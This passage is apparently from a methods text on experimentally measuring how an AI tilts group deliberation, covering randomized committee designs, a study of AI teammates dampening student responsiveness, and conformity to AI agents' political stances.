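The spread is the standard deviation within the group, and the side is 1 if the group's average started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. Suppose members rate A at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 before the discussion and at 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 afterward. The spread falls from 0.20 to 0.06, so homogenization is 0.14. The average rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so polarization is 0.1. If committees are randomly assigned to the tilted or the neutral AI, a difference in these averages between the two conditions is an effect of the AI.

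Shirado (2025) recruited 557 people to test whether AI help with individuals' messages changes patterns in the whole group. Participants chatted in sessions averaging 9.4 people, so the sample for effects on whole groups is about 59 sessions.

Randomizing committees doesn't tell researchers why a particular member changed her mind. A mediation analysis of individual members would compare those who took up a fact with those who did not, but the members who did not may have heard it from those who did. Suppose one member raises the hospital's plan and all five then vote for A. Comparing her vote with the other four would suggest that the plan had no effect, although it may have decided all five votes.

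Comparing members across committees brings back the problem of curious members. Each vote can also depend on which of the five members took up the fact, and nobody randomized that.

An experimenter can learn more by also randomizing who gets the information. In half of the committees, the AI privately tells one randomly chosen member about the hospital's plan, and in the other half it tells nobody. Suppose the final secret ballots look like this:

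| Members | Support for A |
|---|---|
| In committees where the AI told nobody | 40% |
| Told by the AI | 60% |
| Colleagues of the member it told | 52% |

A member's support rises by 12 points when a colleague is informed and by 20 when the member is told, including the effect of anything colleagues say in response. Comparing members only within the same committee would show a difference of 8 points and miss most of both effects. We still can't tell from this design whether the 12 points came from the fact itself, the way the informed member presented it, or pressure to agree with her. A secret ballot right after the AI's message, before anyone has spoken, would at least separate the AI's direct influence on members from what the discussion adds.

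### When the AI takes up the conversation

An AI can also change how members treat one another. Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, studied this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026. They randomly assigned students to 17 teams of three students or 16 teams of two students and an AI. The AI was a small Google model that played a fellow team member, not a facilitator. Each team spent about 18 minutes chatting about whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Midway through, the team learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

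The AI talked the most in all 16 of its teams, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The researchers used a language analysis to measure how much the students picked up on what others had written (responsivity) and how much others picked up on what they had written (social impact):

| Average per student | Teams with an AI | All-human teams |
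|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Both language measures were about a third lower with the AI. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. Students in AI teams also felt that voice and influence were shared less equally, and that result was clearer.

A message from the AI can take up attention that members would have given each other, even if it adds no facts and however it is worded. None of the three channels captures this influence. In the factorial experiment, every committee gets one message from the AI, so any such effect is about the same in all eight cells and largely cancels out when the cells are compared. It would show up in a comparison with committees that have no AI.

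The study does not establish that the AI's talkativeness caused the change. The students in AI teams had only one human teammate instead of two, and that alone could affect how they responded to each other. Including teams of two students without an AI would help separate these explanations. Graffius (*A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, 2026) also points out that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked. Within the AI teams, students felt less valued the more it dominated (r = −0.52), but if each team counts as one observation, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03.

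The AI's settings may also matter. Graffius reports that each message was limited to 50 tokens, or roughly 35 to 40 words, which may partly explain why the AI wrote so often and included so little in each one. A newer model with a different role might behave quite differently. The gap did not measurably grow or shrink during the session. Nixon and colleagues took this as a sign that the gap appeared immediately, but 33 teams are too few to rule out a moderate change over time.

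Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people talk less when an AI joins. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI communicated less often and more briefly than human teams, and the gap widened as the task got harder. But *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found no significant difference in how much learners wrote. The median was 10 messages without an AI, 12 with a supportive AI and 11 with a contrarian one, and participation was about equally balanced in all three conditions. These measures don't show whether students paid less attention to one another's messages.

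An AI can bring the humans in a group closer together. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, the teams with an unhelpful, robotic-sounding AI were the most cohesive, as measured by their use of pronouns such as "we". The researchers suggest that the members bonded against the AI as an outsider.

Nobody measured the quality of the Irvine teams' decisions, so it is unclear whether the lower responsiveness did any harm. A grants committee could make a worse decision if a member mentions the hospital's plan and nobody responds. To test this, the foundation could randomly have the AI post either two or twelve messages. Both conditions would include the same two messages about the applications, and the ten extra messages would concern neither program.

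### Going along with the group

Members may also move toward A because their colleagues seem to favor it. Cleone Mitsui and Yuta Kawamura of Osaka Metropolitan University tested this conformity with 360 Americans in a study published in June 2026. Actu Alt Plus' *Chat de groupe* (2026) describes how participants imagined they had just joined a company and three colleagues had invited them to an informal chat. Participants knew the colleagues were AI agents. The agents consistently took either liberal or conservative positions on gun rights, immigration, abortion, childhood vaccination and teaching about gender in primary school.

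A language model then rated the participants' messages from −2 (very liberal) to 2 (very conservative). The average was 0.21 in conservative chats and −0.56 in liberal ones. In a second experiment, which also accounted for participants' ideology before the chat, the averages were 0.12 and −0.38. Dolan (2026), in *People shift their political opinions to match the room*, reports that both experiments assigned participants to chats at random, so the chat caused the difference.

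In the second experiment, prior convictions explained 22 percent of the variation between participants and the chat's leaning explained 4 percent. An effect of 4 percent is larger than it sounds, because with two equal groups it corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Both percentages describe variation across the sample, not shares of the influence on any one person. In a sample with more varied convictions, the chat would explain less of the variation even if it moved everyone just as much.

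The study measured what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) distinguishes compliance (going along with others) from conversion (a change of belief). Mitsui and Kawamura's agents also stated and defended opinions, so some participants may have found their arguments convincing. A version in which the agents state a position without reasons would come closer to isolating conformity.

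Conformity can greatly increase the effect that an AI's influence on one member has on the group's decision. Suppose the first of five members to speak announces a vote, and each of the other four has a 40 percent chance of voting for A regardless. A then wins 52 percent of the time if the first speaker backs it and 18 percent of the time otherwise, a difference of 35 points. If the others instead have a 50 percent chance of voting for A when the first speaker backs it and a 30 percent chance otherwise, A's chances of winning become 69 and 8 percent, a difference of 60 points. An AI that raises only the first speaker's chance of backing A by 10 points would therefore raise A's chance of winning by 3.5 points without conformity and 6 points with it.

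However, discussion does not always produce strong conformity. Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls and found no routine or strong homogenization or polarization. Members' views did tend faintly to converge, but the researchers argue that this could come from weighing the same arguments as well as from a wish to fit in, so we can't infer the cause from convergence alone. These discussions were designed to be balanced and open-minded, and a Deliberative Poll need not end in a joint decision, so a committee that has to choose one program may feel more pressure to agree.

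The foundation could measure the pressure directly by randomizing both the AI and whether the final vote is open or secret. Suppose the tilted AI adds 20 points to A's share when members vote openly and 12 when they vote in secret. Open voting then adds 8 points to the AI's effect, most likely through compliance. The other 12 points could still include conformity, since some members may have come to believe what they at first only went along with.
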